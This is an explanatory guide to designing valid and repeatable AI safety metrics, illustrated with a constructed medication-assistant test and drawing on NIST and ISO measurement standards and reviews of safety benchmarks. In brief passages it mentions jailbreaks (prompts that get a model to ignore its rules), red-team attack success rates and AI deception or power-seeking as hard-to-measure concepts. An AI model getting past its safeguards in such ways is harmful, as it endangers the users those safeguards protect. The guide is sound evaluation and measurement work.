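# Designing valid and repeatable metrics for AI safety evaluation

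## Measures, metrics and the standards that define them

A safety metric for an AI system is a number intended to help decide whether to release the system, restrict it or send it back for repair. Examples include the share of its answers that could injure a user and the share of attacks that get past its safeguards. The metric has to measure safety itself rather than something that tends to accompany it, and repeated measurements have to give about the same result. Much of the basic vocabulary for such metrics comes from measurement standards that information security specialists wrote well before anyone tested chatbots.

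In a constructed example, an operator runs a public assistant that answers questions about medication. To test it, the operator writes 100 situations in 10 wordings each, for 1,000 questions in total. A judge is the person or model that labels each answer safe or unsafe. Here an automated judge flags 50 of the answers, or 5%, as unsafe. The operator wants the true unsafe rate to be below 2%.

Nobody can act on "5% unsafe" until its meaning is clear. It is the share of answers to the test questions that a judge flagged, here 50 in 1,000, and real users may ask other questions. The flags can also be wrong. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in twenty would produce about 50 flags even for an assistant that never gives unsafe advice. The 50 flags may come from five situations that go wrong in every wording, which suggests five gaps in what the assistant knows, or from fifty situations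 that go wrong once each, which suggests that it has trouble with phrasing. Each flag counts the same, whether the answer gave a fatal dose or left out a caution about alcohol. Nobody knows yet whether a second run would give 50 flags or 35. The target concerns the unsafe rate, which is the share of answers that are unsafe under a stated definition and test procedure, and the operator has so far stated neither.

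### Assessment, measurement, measure, metric

*Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) distinguishes four terms that are near synonyms in everyday speech. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guide in December 2024 as SP 800-55v1, to replace one from 2008. It defines an *assessment* as any act of evaluating, estimating or judging against defined criteria. *Measurement* is the narrower process of obtaining quantitative values by quantitative methods, and *measures* are the quantifiable and objective values that result. A *metric* is a measure or other assessment result designed to track progress, help with decisions and improve performance with respect to a set target.

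The 50 flags and the 5% are measures, and the 5% also serves as a metric once the operator compares it with the 2% target. A pharmacist who checks twenty answers against a checklist and reports that the assistant is "mostly careful" has made an assessment but hasn't measured anything. Practitioners use these terms more loosely. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27004*, a commentary for practitioners, notes that the profession commonly speaks of "security metrics" where the standards committee speaks of measures.

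Schroeder and colleagues count a number as a measure only if it keeps its value outside the assessment that produced it. For example, if 98% of authorised accounts belong to current employees, an auditor in another country would understand that figure in the same way. When a consultant rates an organisation "level 3" on a maturity model, however, the 3 combines several qualities and means nothing to a reader without the model. Schroeder and colleagues call this kind of result semi-quantitative. Their distinction draws on the four scales that the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out in 1946, though they disagree with him about how many of the four count as measurement.

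| Scale | What the values carry | Example from the medication test | Status for Schroeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | A class and nothing more | The label "safe" or "unsafe" on one answer | Data gathering |
| Ordinal | An order, with no fixed distance between ranks | A harm score from 1 to 5 | Ranking |
| Interval | Equal steps, no true zero | The clock time of an answer | Measurement |
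| Ratio | Equal steps and a true zero | The number of flagged answers | Measurement |

A single safety label is nominal, but the number of "unsafe" labels is a count with a true zero, so a test made of yes-or-no verdicts can yield a measure. Harm scores do not yield a measure in this way. A 1-to-5 rating of harm is the same kind of result as a 1-to-5 rating of how well an organisation responds to incidents, which Schroeder and colleagues list among their semi-quantitative results.

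An average of harm grades depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. Suppose one assistant gives two bad answers that score 3 and 3, and another gives two that score 1 and 5. Both average 3. If the graders then renumber the worst grade as 10, because a death seems much worse than a 5, the second assistant's average rises to 5.5 while the first stays at 3, even though the answers and the order of the grades are the same. An operator who cares about severity does better to count the answers in the two worst grades. Renumbering the grades doesn't change that count, though it still depends on where the graders draw the line between grades. The harm score can remain part of a metric, because the definition of a metric admits assessment results that are not measures.

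Metrologists, who study measurement itself, define measurement more broadly. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, in which eight international organisations take part, maintains the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, or VIM. The third edition (JCGM, 2012) treats ordinal properties as quantities that one can measure. The draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went out for a vote from April to July 2026, keeps that position. On this view, a harm score is a measurement. But the draft also states that ordinal properties have no defined differences or ratios, so neither view supports averaging harm scores. A new chapter on nominal properties includes an entry for the uncertainty of an "examination", the draft's term for determining which class a thing belongs to. An automated judge that sorts answers into safe and unsafe is performing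 an examination, so its verdicts also carry uncertainty.

### Where the rules come from

The theory behind the security standards comes from software engineering. *Systems and software engineering — Measurement process* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15939, 2017) provides the chain of terms that leads from a base measure, such as a count, to an indicator that somebody can act on. Its definition of a base measure builds on the VIM's "base quantity". The standard leaves users to choose their own measures for a clearly defined purpose rather than listing recommended ones, and its introduction warns against measurement that only accumulates data. The process can be applied outside software, so AI evaluators could in principle use it.

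ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, processes and controls an organisation uses to protect its information. Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to evaluate how well its security performs. The organisation must determine what to monitor and measure, which methods to use, who takes the measurements and when, and who analyses the results and when. It must also keep documented evidence of the results. Clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, the corresponding standard for AI management systems, sets a similar requirement.

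Neither duty includes instructions for meeting it. For security, ISO/IEC (2016) provides guidance in ISO/IEC 27004. The committee restructured the second edition around clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 27001:2013, but its theoretical foundation is still 15939. The guidance adds no requirements, and ISO/IEC stresses that suitable measures vary with an organisation's size, sector and risks. A long annex gives worked examples, which ISO27001security counts at 35 and rates as mixed in quality.

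These editions are ageing, though each is still current. ISO/IEC/IEEE last confirmed 15939 in 2022, and work on a revision began on 5 August 2026, according to *Systems and software engineering*, a project entry by DIN, the German standards institute. ISO27001security reported in February 2026 that the committee plans a third edition of ISO/IEC 27004 before 2028, to match the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. Until it appears, readers have to apply guidance written for an earlier edition of ISO/IEC 27001 to the 2022 requirements.

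### Repeatability and reproducibility

Whether a measurement can be repeated with the same result depends on which conditions stay the same, and the VIM has separate terms for different sets of conditions. JCGM first defines *precision* as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under specified conditions. Metrologists usually quantify imprecision instead, for example as the standard deviation of the results.

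*Repeatability* is precision when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same and the measurements are repeated within a short time. *Reproducibility* is precision when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and the measuring systems may use different procedures. JCGM adds that a specification should state, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not. Without that information, the claim that a result "reproduced" means very little.

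In the medication test, the object being measured is the assistant. The measuring system consists of the questions, the judge and the harness, which is the software that presents the questions and collects the answers. Suppose the operator runs the test three times in one afternoon and gets 50, 47 and 53 flags. The standard deviation is 3 flags, or 0.3 percentage points, which is good repeatability, though on a small sample. A university team then repeats the test with its own harness and judge and gets 31 flags. The result is repeatable but poorly reproducible, and the operator could not have discovered this by rerunning the test with the same judge.

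JCGM has a third term, *intermediate precision*, for repeats at the same location and with the same procedure over a longer period, during which operators, calibrations or measuring systems may change. Much routine monitoring of an AI system fits this description, because one team repeats one written procedure every few months, perhaps with a new version of the judge. Unlike a block of steel on a scale, the assistant may itself change between runs if the supplier updates it, and a different result may then be correct.

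Schroeder and colleagues ask for much the same properties under other names. They say a measure has *replicability* if it gives consistent results under identical conditions, and *consistency* if it does not depend on who carries it out. Replicability is close to the VIM's repeatability, and consistency is close to its reproducibility. Because some fields swap the meanings of "replicable" and "reproducible", it is safer to check which conditions are meant than to rely on the word.

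### Two meanings of "valid"

Clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires methods that ensure "valid results", and a note to the clause adds that results should be comparable and reproducible to count as valid. Clause 5.3 of the guidance expands on this in four points, all of which apply to AI testing with little difficulty.

- Scope and context should stay fixed between measurements. If the operator adds questions about children's doses in spring, the spring rate no longer compares with the winter rate.
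- A change of method generally breaks comparability, and it may take a parallel run of the old and the new method to restore it. An operator who wants to replace the judge can have both judges label the same 1,000 answers first.
- Subjective elements need defined criteria. "Flag anything unsafe" leaves far more to the judge's discretion than a written list of dangerous errors.
- Some results do not reproduce one by one but are valid in aggregate. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so one question may draw a safe answer today and an unsafe one tomorrow, while the total over 1,000 questions barely moves.

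Psychometrics, the discipline that builds and checks psychological tests, uses "validity" differently, to mean whether the evidence supports the way people interpret a score. An intelligence test may give each person the same score every time and still fail to measure intelligence.

Results can be comparable, and reproducible across operators, places and instruments, but still be wrong. Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too heavy. A patient who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times and gets a reading of 72 kg each time. A second nurse also gets 72 kg, as does a clinic across town that uses another scale from the same faulty batch. When the patient loses 3 kg, the reading falls to 69 kg, so the change is correct even though every reading is 2 kg too high.

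JCGM would call the extra 2 kg a *systematic measurement error*, the part of the error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. Repeating the measurement cannot reveal it. Detecting it requires weighing a known mass, or at least using a second scale that does not share the fault. The second remedy matters for AI tests because laboratories that all use the same model as a judge, like the two clinics, share any systematic error it has, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

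The first remedy is harder to come by, because no reference object exists for "gives unsafe medication advice". That phrase names a *construct*, an abstract property that can only be inferred from observations. If the automated judge in fact flags every answer that fails to send the user to a doctor, it will flag 50 answers today and 50 next week, in any laboratory that uses it, but the 5% will measure only how often that referral is missing. Subtracting 2 kg corrects the scale, but no correction factor can turn the frequency of a stock phrase into the frequency of dangerous advice. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct, and none of the four points in clause 5.3 covers it.

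Security specialists know this problem from experience. Schroeder and colleagues describe phishing tests, in which an organisation sends its own staff fake fraudulent emails and counts who falls for them. A badly designed test may show a better success rate but reveal less about whether staff would recognise a well-made fraud. They conclude only that numbers alone may not give a full picture. In AI safety, the construct is usually vaguer than "clicked on the link", so this problem is probably the larger of the two.

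### Safety benchmarks and the state of AI metrology

Most published numbers on AI model safety come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as questions, prompts or tasks, with a rule for scoring the responses, used to compare systems. In a safety benchmark, the items might be requests for help with a crime or situations in which a careless answer would hurt someone. The medication test would become a benchmark if the operator fixed the 1,000 questions and the judge's instructions and let other developers test their assistants with them.

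*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities in AI safety. It grew out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025 that drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of leading AI developers and government institutes. It observed that researchers had only recently begun to study metrology in the context of AI risk, and that current approaches generally lack "standardisation, repeatability, and precision". Those are failures of validity in ISO/IEC's sense. It also reported failures in the other sense, since benchmarks and audits often do poorly at separating real capabilities from artefacts of test-taking, predicting behaviour in actual use, and capturing abstract concepts such as deception or the tendency to seek power.

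One of Song and colleagues' examples concerns evaluations of the values that AI systems express, where simple features of the experimental design can produce very different results. This is a reproducibility failure, and it also casts doubt on the construct, since a system whose "values" change with the layout of the questionnaire may have no stable values to measure. Song and colleagues did not count failures across benchmarks, so their verdict, which dates from spring 2025, is the judgement of a large and varied group of specialists and gives no error rate for the field.

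Developers and regulators use thresholds, which are levels of measured capability or risk that call for specific action. An imprecise measure forces them to leave large safety margins around these thresholds. If the medication test could be wrong by 3 percentage points in either direction, a measured rate of 1% would not show that the operator had met the 2% target.

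## Deciding what the metric is for and what it should capture

The operator of the medication assistant has a target and 50 flagged answers, but hasn't yet written down which decision the test is meant to inform. That decision, or the question behind it, is called the *information need*. A usable statement of it specifies the decision, who makes it, the system and setting, and the claim a result would support.

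### The decision behind the number

The same 1,000 questions could inform several decisions, but each needs a different measure. If the operator is choosing between two suppliers' models, only the difference between their failure rates matters, so a judge that flags too many answers matters little if it is equally strict with both. If the operator is deciding whether to open the assistant to the public, the absolute failure rate matters, and the same judge could lead the operator to hold back a safe product. An engineer deciding what to fix first needs the failures broken down by situation and has little use for an overall rate.

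Recent guidance therefore puts the purpose first. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they build or run anything, and to include the reason in their report. NAAIMES is short for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are nine countries and the European Union, and its earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Two NIST drafts also start with the purpose. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the first draft, places objectives before the choice of benchmark and says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes the second, a four-stage method for building a custom assessment from an organisation's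 own objectives. The comment period for that draft closed only on 6 October 2026.

Schroeder and colleagues build the same idea into the form an organisation uses to document a measure. The form has fields for the goal, what is in and out of scope, and the "information customer", the person and department who will review the data. In their example, if nobody checks the measure against the goal, an organisation that cares most about keeping its public website available might track the average number of port scans per day (attempts by outsiders to find open entry points). The count could be accurate and informative but have no bearing on availability.

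The metric's purpose also determines which mistakes matter more. NAAIMES mentions software that screens job applicants. One employer may want high recall, so that the software misses few strong candidates, while another wants high precision, so that few weak ones reach an interview. An operator about to release a medication assistant also wants high recall, because a dangerous answer that the test misses will reach the public, whereas a false alarm takes a pharmacist a few minutes to reread.

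The claim a metric is meant to support needs to be defined as carefully as the decision it will inform. GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, judged it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but wanted more clarity when people extend the interpretation from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Similarly, the medication test might support the claim that fewer than 2% of answers to questions of a stated kind are unsafe, but not the broader claim that the assistant is safe.

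### Defining the construct

After settling on a claim, the evaluator has to define the construct it contains. NAAIMES ask for a precise operational definition, a statement of scope that includes what is left out, and separate measurement of any parts of the construct. The wording follows a checklist by Bean and colleagues almost exactly, so the two documents are closer to one recommendation than to two independent ones.

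An operational definition lets someone decide, given a question and an answer, whether the answer counts. "Gives unsafe medication advice" is too vague for this. One pharmacist may count only dangerous doses, while another also counts an answer that recommends a sensible medicine without listing its side effects. If they disagree about 30 of the 1,000 answers, that is 3%, which is larger than the 2% target.

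Separating the types of failure matters because they need different fixes. A 5% failure rate could consist almost entirely of wrong doses, which better reference data might fix. It could also consist of missed emergencies, where the assistant answers the literal question and ignores the chest pain the user mentioned in passing.

For contested concepts, Bean and colleagues recommend also defining what the concept is not. Their example is that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. The medication test's definition likewise needs to exclude answers that merely leave out the referral to a doctor.

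Convenience can also distort the definition. NAAIMES warns that deciding to automate grading creates pressure to choose constructs that a machine can score easily. A few lines of code can check whether an answer contains the words "ask your doctor", but checking whether a dose endangers someone with kidney disease takes pharmacological knowledge. An operator who starts with the available software is likely to measure whether the phrase appears instead of whether the dose is safe.

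### Capability, tendency, safeguards and harm

Several properties are called safety, and NAAIMES distinguishes the kinds of evaluation that address them. A *capability* evaluation measures what a model can do. A *propensity* evaluation measures how likely it is to behave in a certain way. *Safeguard* testing, often called red-teaming, probes a system as an attacker would, to find ways around its protections. A *human uplift* study measures whether people do a task better with the system than with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search.

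Paracetamol is harmless at the right dose but can destroy the liver above it. A capability test would check whether an AI assistant can state the maximum daily dose. A propensity test would check whether it mentions that limit when a user says they are taking two cold remedies that both contain the drug. A safeguard test would check whether someone posing as a nurse can talk it into describing a lethal dose. A measure of harm would show whether the assistant's users overdose more often than people who read the leaflet, which test questions cannot establish without data on people.

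An assistant can have one of these properties without another. For example, it may know the maximum dose but fail to mention it. More capability can also make a system less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2, a weak early language model, with GPT-5. GPT-5 is far more coherent and knowledgeable, but an assessor might judge it less safe because it could help to design a weapon, which GPT-2 can't do.

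The test conditions differ too. Evaluators who want to know what a model is capable of adjust the prompts until it performs at its best, but those who want to know how it behaves with the public should leave the prompts as the public would write them, including spelling mistakes. NAAIMES deal largely with capability and place propensity, safeguard and uplift evaluations outside their document's scope, so it will help an evaluator of the medication assistant less than its title suggests.

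### Four types of measure

Schroeder and colleagues sort information security measures into four types by what they show about an organisation's controls (its countermeasures against risk). The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Type | What it covers | AI example | Nearest AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Whether controls are in place | Percentage of models red-teamed before release | None: it records work done |
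| Effectiveness | How well controls work | Share of attacks that succeed with a filter on, against the share with it off | Safeguard test, or a propensity test before and after safety training |
| Efficiency | How quickly controls respond | Mean time from the first report of an unsafe answer to its repair | None: the data come from an incident log |
| Impact | Consequences for the organisation's mission | Injuries to users who followed an answer, and the cost of claims | Study of harm in use |

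The fit is imperfect in two ways. Capability has no row, because all four types describe controls and capability belongs to the thing under control. A security team would consider capability earlier, when listing its assets and the threats to them. The impact type is also narrower than its name suggests. The items that Schroeder and colleagues list under it are mainly costs, savings, fines, contractual penalties and public trust, which are all consequences for the organisation. AI evaluators should count a patient's injury in itself, but under this type it would count only if it led to a lawsuit or if the organisation had made patients' welfare part of its mission.

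The percentage of models red-teamed measures implementation, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of effectiveness, as implementation measures often are. Suppose one developer red-teams all ten of its models for an afternoon each, and 40% of the attacks succeed. Another red-teams five of its ten models for a month each and fixes the problems it finds, after which 2% of the same attacks succeed on those five. The first developer reports 100% and the second 50%, because the percentage doesn't reflect how hard the testers tried, what they found or whether anyone fixed it.

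A practitioner writing in Corporate Compliance Insights reports the same experience with audits. Organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

The percentage is still useful. An attack success rate cannot be measured until someone has attacked the model, and a manager would know from a drop in the percentage from 100% to 70% that three in ten models are being released untested. Schroeder and colleagues say that organisations never fully retire implementation measures, because these record what exists, but that effort should move to the other types of measure once the controls are in place.

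### How well existing benchmarks define their constructs

Bean and colleagues examined how often the builders of language-model benchmarks do this definitional work. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model then screened out irrelevant articles, and the team checked its decisions against human labels on a sample of 50. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

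The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark. Two reviewers independently coded 46 randomly chosen articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This moderate agreement is enough to support conclusions about broad patterns, but not about differences of a few percentage points.

Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they measured. Bean and colleagues classed 47.8% of those as measuring a contested concept, meaning one with competing definitions or no clear definition. Elsewhere in the paper they give 47.8% as a share of all the benchmarks, so the overall share is between about 37% and 48%. Benchmarks of alignment, the effort to make systems behave as people intend, often measured contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". The concept being measured had several parts in 61.2% of cases.

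Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, including its scope and its parts.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) require a particular output format, which can itself defeat a model that has the skill in question.
3. Build a representative set of items, preferably by random or stratified sampling.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data, and compare results with those on the original.
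5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, by checking for it and keeping some items back.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether they come from the phenomenon or from something else.
8. Justify the construct validity of the benchmark. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence of it.

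They don't expect any benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, but they ask its builders to explain what they skipped. Their sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and most of the benchmarks in it test general abilities such as reasoning and programming, while only 8.1% address alignment.

### What safety benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues reviewed only safety benchmarks, in a paper released in January 2026 and since revised. They searched conference papers and preprints for "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" and "red teaming", and removed by hand the papers that did not introduce a benchmark. They then coded the benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped yielding new patterns, which happened after 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. Each benchmark was coded by one author and checked by another.

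This stopping rule is suited to identifying kinds of flaw but less suited to estimating percentages, because a sample large enough to contain every kind may not contain them in the right proportions. Yu and colleagues call their exact counts indicative trends rather than precise measurements.

| Feature of the benchmark | Number out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Tests known risks with predefined triggers | 170 |
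| Tests risks that people anticipate but understand poorly | 33 |
| Tests risks documented in other fields but ignored in safety testing | 5 |
| Finds risks that nobody had foreseen | 2 |
| Grounds its definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or societal standard | 79 |
| Relies mainly or only on pass/fail proportions | 166 |
| Relies on isolated, single-turn interactions | 143 |
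| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 |
| Gives a principled justification for those levels | 14 |

The first four rows divide the whole sample by whether safety testers are aware of a risk and whether anyone understands it. A list of old jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) belongs in the first row, and a program that searches for new ones belongs in the second. The third row includes distribution shift, the loss of performance when a model is given data unlike its training data, which machine-learning researchers know well but safety benchmarks seldom test. One of the two benchmarks in the fourth row tested several models together and revealed herding, which appears only when models interact.

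The focus on known risks comes partly from the method. People write a fixed list of questions with a danger already in mind, so few questions are likely to target unforeseen ones. Failing to state a benchmark's limits is more avoidable. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks document both the risks they cover and those they exclude, and found an explicit specification of risks in only 72 of the 210.

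A pass/fail benchmark yields a proper count, so it is not defective in itself, but the count ignores severity. Grading the harm would help, but of the 36 benchmarks that did so, 22 gave no principled basis for their grades. Some relied on their builders' judgement, some on labels from a language model, and others gave no reason. Yu and colleagues also propose ways to turn failure rates into estimates of risk.

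Single-turn tests miss anything that develops over a conversation. A user might mention in her first message that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and ask in her fourth whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. If a test included only the last question, the model would give a reasonable answer and pass. The medication test would miss this danger too, because it consists of 1,000 separate questions.

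### Whether safety can be one construct

Yu and colleagues hold that safety "is not a unitary concept". They want benchmark developers to name the harms they address, such as toxicity, bias or manipulation, define each one, and state whose values decide what counts as harm. They criticise HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, for reporting a single attack success rate across very different categories of behaviour, which hides differences in risk. In an undated draft on AI measurement, NIST similarly doubted that a single metric could be meaningful for AI in general, because the applications, settings and properties that people want to measure are too varied.

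Yu and colleagues nevertheless adopt one broad definition of AI safety, as the endeavour to prevent or mitigate harms from AI systems. The definition describes a field of work, like medicine, rather than a property to be measured with a single number.

One argument for a headline score is that release is usually a yes-or-no decision, so someone has to combine the evidence, either openly with stated weights or privately in a meeting. Another is that buyers and ministers will not read forty separate rates. Bean and colleagues grant that a benchmark combining several measures of the same concept can be useful when no single measure is adequate. A combined score can also keep its parts visible. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's evaluation programme ARIA aggregates its results into a tree with several levels that evaluators can zoom in on.

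A composite metric can be meaningful even if its parts have little in common. A consumer price index, for example, combines bread and rent, whose prices can move in opposite directions, but it weights them by what households spend. A safety index has no agreed source of weights. Suppose one assistant gives dangerous advice in 1% of answers and leaks personal data in 5%, while a second gives dangerous advice in 5% and leaks data in 1%. An equal-weight average gives both 3%. If dangerous advice counts double, the first scores about 2.3% and the second about 3.7%. If leaks count double, the order flips. When one system is better on every part, any positive weights give the same ranking, so combining the parts does no harm. Otherwise, the ranking depends on the judgment of whoever chose the weights.

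The critics therefore have the stronger argument about measurement, but an operator still has to make one decision about release. It can do so without a combined score by setting a limit for each kind of harm and releasing the system only if it stays within all of them. A good record on privacy then cannot offset a bad one on doses. The limits still involve value judgements, but each judgement concerns one harm, so it is easier to state and to challenge.

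### The medication test

The operator in the constructed example can now write down the information need.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to open the current version of the assistant to the public |
| Decision-taker | The operator's head of clinical safety |
| System | The whole assistant as users would meet it, including the model, its instructions, its reference data and its filters |
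| Setting | Adults who ask one typed question, in English, about their own medicines |
| Claim | In this setting, fewer than 2% of answers are unsafe |

The construct needs a definition that a pharmacist could apply to a single answer. An answer is unsafe if an adult who followed it would run a serious risk of an injury that needs medical treatment, and a competent pharmacist with the same information would have warned them or advised otherwise. It has four parts, which the operator records separately:

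- a dose or timing that is dangerous for the person described;
- silence about a dangerous interaction, or about a condition that makes the medicine dangerous, when the user has mentioned the other drug or the condition;
- dangerous advice to start, stop or replace a medicine;
- failure to send the user to urgent care when the question describes signs of an emergency.

The definition excludes rude or incomplete answers that would do no serious harm if followed. Refusals, except in emergencies, go into a separate count, because otherwise an assistant that declined every ordinary question would score close to perfect. Deliberate attempts to trick the assistant belong in a safeguard test, and injuries to users belong in an incident log. Questions about children and conversations of several turns are also out of scope. They could still lead to harm, so if the public version would accept them,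 the head of clinical safety needs either separate evidence about them or a way to block them.

The target covers all four parts together, so an assistant could meet it with a rate of 1.9% made up entirely of missed emergencies. The head of clinical safety may well want a stricter limit for that part. Under the definition, an answer that gives the right dose in an ordinary situation is safe even if it omits the stock phrase and never mentions a doctor, so a judge that flags it has made an error.

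## Writing the measure down, from counts to an indicator

The operator of the medication assistant now has a decision to inform and a definition of "unsafe" that a pharmacist can apply to a single answer. The operator also needs to write down every step between the answers and the decision, so that somebody else can start from the same answers, get the same number and see what it means for the release.

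### From an attribute to an indicator

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15939 sets out these steps, and the security guidance in ISO/IEC 27004 (*Information technology*, 2016) rests on the same theory. Practical Software Measurement's *Measurement Information Model*, a chapter for software managers, explains the model with examples such as productivity. An analyst counts semicolons to measure a program's size and adds up timecards to get the hours spent on it. Size divided by hours gives productivity, and the average over past projects becomes a basis for planning the next one.

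The constructed medication test goes through the same steps.

| Step | What it is | In the medication test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | A property of the thing under study that people or machines can distinguish | Whether an answer is unsafe under the written definition |
| Measurement method | A general sequence of operations that places the attribute on a scale | Ask each question once, have a judge apply the definition, count the flags |
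| Base measure | The value the method yields for one attribute, independent of other measures | 50 flagged answers; 1,000 answers judged |
| Measurement function | A calculation that combines base measures | Flagged answers divided by answers judged |
| Derived measure | The result of that calculation | 5% |
| Analytical model | A calculation that combines measures with a decision criterion | Compare the rate with the target |
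| Decision criterion | A threshold, target or pattern that shows whether to act or investigate | Below 2% |
| Indicator | The evaluation that answers the information need | Target missed, so the assistant stays closed to the public |

The 5% becomes an indicator only when it is compared with an operator's goal. An operator who just wanted to improve on an older version's 8% rate would get the opposite indicator from the same 5%.

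A method is general, and ISO/IEC/IEEE uses the term *measurement procedure* for the specific operations of one measurement. If the method is to have a judge apply the definition, the procedure includes the judge's version, the exact wording of its instructions and a rule for answers that are cut off. Two laboratories can use the same method and still get different numbers because their procedures differ.

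ISO/IEC/IEEE also divides methods into subjective ones, which involve human judgement, and objective ones, which use numerical rules. Practical Software Measurement prefers objective methods where possible because they are usually more accurate and repeatable. A language model that acts as a judge fits neither class well. No human assesses the answer, but there is no numerical rule for dangerous advice either, and the model follows written instructions to reach a verdict, much as a person would. An operator who classes the judge as objective because it is software will trust it too much, since only the counting of flags is objective, not the decision to assign them.

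The unsafe rate needs a written rule for its denominator. Suppose the assistant declines 200 of the 1,000 questions and the judge flags 50 of the 800 answers. The unsafe rate is 5% of the questions asked but 6.25% of the answers given. The operator already counts refusals separately, except in emergencies, so the denominator should exclude them.

Practical Software Measurement advises organisations to standardise their base measures and stay flexible about indicators, because managers' questions change more often than the things they measure. For an AI test, this means keeping the label for every answer. With 1,000 labelled answers, an operator can later work out the rate of missed emergencies or compare two suppliers' models question by question, neither of which is possible from a single figure such as "5%".

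The weakest part of the model is the *measurable concept*, the ISO/IEC/IEEE term for the link between attributes and an information need. It comes before any arithmetic, and it can be wrong even if every later step is correct. In the productivity case, it is the belief that past projects are a sound guide to future ones. In the medication test, it is the belief that flags on 1,000 invented questions reflect the danger to real users.

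### The documentation sheet

Schroeder and colleagues suggest twelve fields for recording a measure, as a starting point that organisations can adapt. For the constructed test, the operator might fill them in like this before the first run.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unique ID | MED-01, version 1 |
| Goal | The public assistant does not injure its users; a version opens to the public only if its advice is safe enough |
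| Scope | In: the whole assistant, answering single typed questions in English from adults about their own medicines. Out: questions about children, longer conversations, attempts to trick the assistant, injuries in use |
| Measure | Percentage of answers that are unsafe under the written four-part definition |
| Type | Effectiveness |
| Formula | Flagged answers ÷ answers judged × 100. Refusals count separately, except in emergencies, where they are unsafe answers |
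| Target | A true unsafe rate below 2% |
| Implementation evidence | Every question, answer and label, with the part of the definition that the answer breached; the versions of the assistant, harness and judge |
| Time-based reference | Date and time of the run; separate intervals for collecting, analysing and reporting |
| Responsible parties | Owner: the product team. Collector: a testing team outside it. Customer: the head of clinical safety |
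| Data source | Harness log and judge's output for 1,000 questions (100 situations in 10 wordings each) |
| Reporting format | The rate and its uncertainty beside the target, with a separate bar for each part of the definition |

Schroeder and colleagues want the measure to begin with a term such as "percentage", "number" or "average", which rules out vague entries like "safety of advice". An analyst uses the implementation evidence to calculate the measure, a reviewer can use it to confirm that the test took place, and an engineer can use it to look for the causes of a bad result. A list of question numbers and labels would be enough for the calculation, but it wouldn't help the engineer, who needs to read the answers.

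The type fits poorly because the unsafe rate reflects the model and all its controls together. The sheet also has no fields for the definition of the construct, the exact version of the system, the judge's error rate or the uncertainty of the result. An AI test needs all four, so evaluators should add them. The operator above had to put the versions in the evidence field. Schroeder and colleagues discuss uncertainty elsewhere and recommend statistics such as standard deviations and confidence intervals, but someone who has only the sheet sees a formula and a target. These gaps matter less for a typical security measure, such as ISO/IEC's example of the percentage of laptops with encrypted disks, because a technician can usually establish whether a disk is encrypted.

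### Who collects the data

The sheet has separate entries for the information owner, who holds the data, and the information collector, who gathers it. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that these be different people where possible, or even people from different departments, to avoid a conflict of interest, but they accept that small organisations may not manage this. ISO/IEC lists seven roles, from the client who wants the information to the communicator who reports it, but is less strict about separating them. It notes that the owner often does the measuring too, and allows an organisation to combine some or possibly all of the roles.

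Separation is useful even if everyone is honest. Practical Software Measurement describes a project in which programmers rate the completeness of their own code from 0 to 1, and warns that wishful thinking will affect the result. It recommends counting only units that have met explicit criteria for completion.

Wishful thinking can bias safety tests in a similar way. Suppose the judge flags 23 of 1,000 answers, or 2.3%, and the product team rereads those 23 and clears five as harmless. The rate falls to 1.8% and the assistant meets its target. Each of the five decisions may be right, but the review could only lower the rate, because nobody reread the 977 answers that passed, where the judge may have missed just as many dangerous ones.

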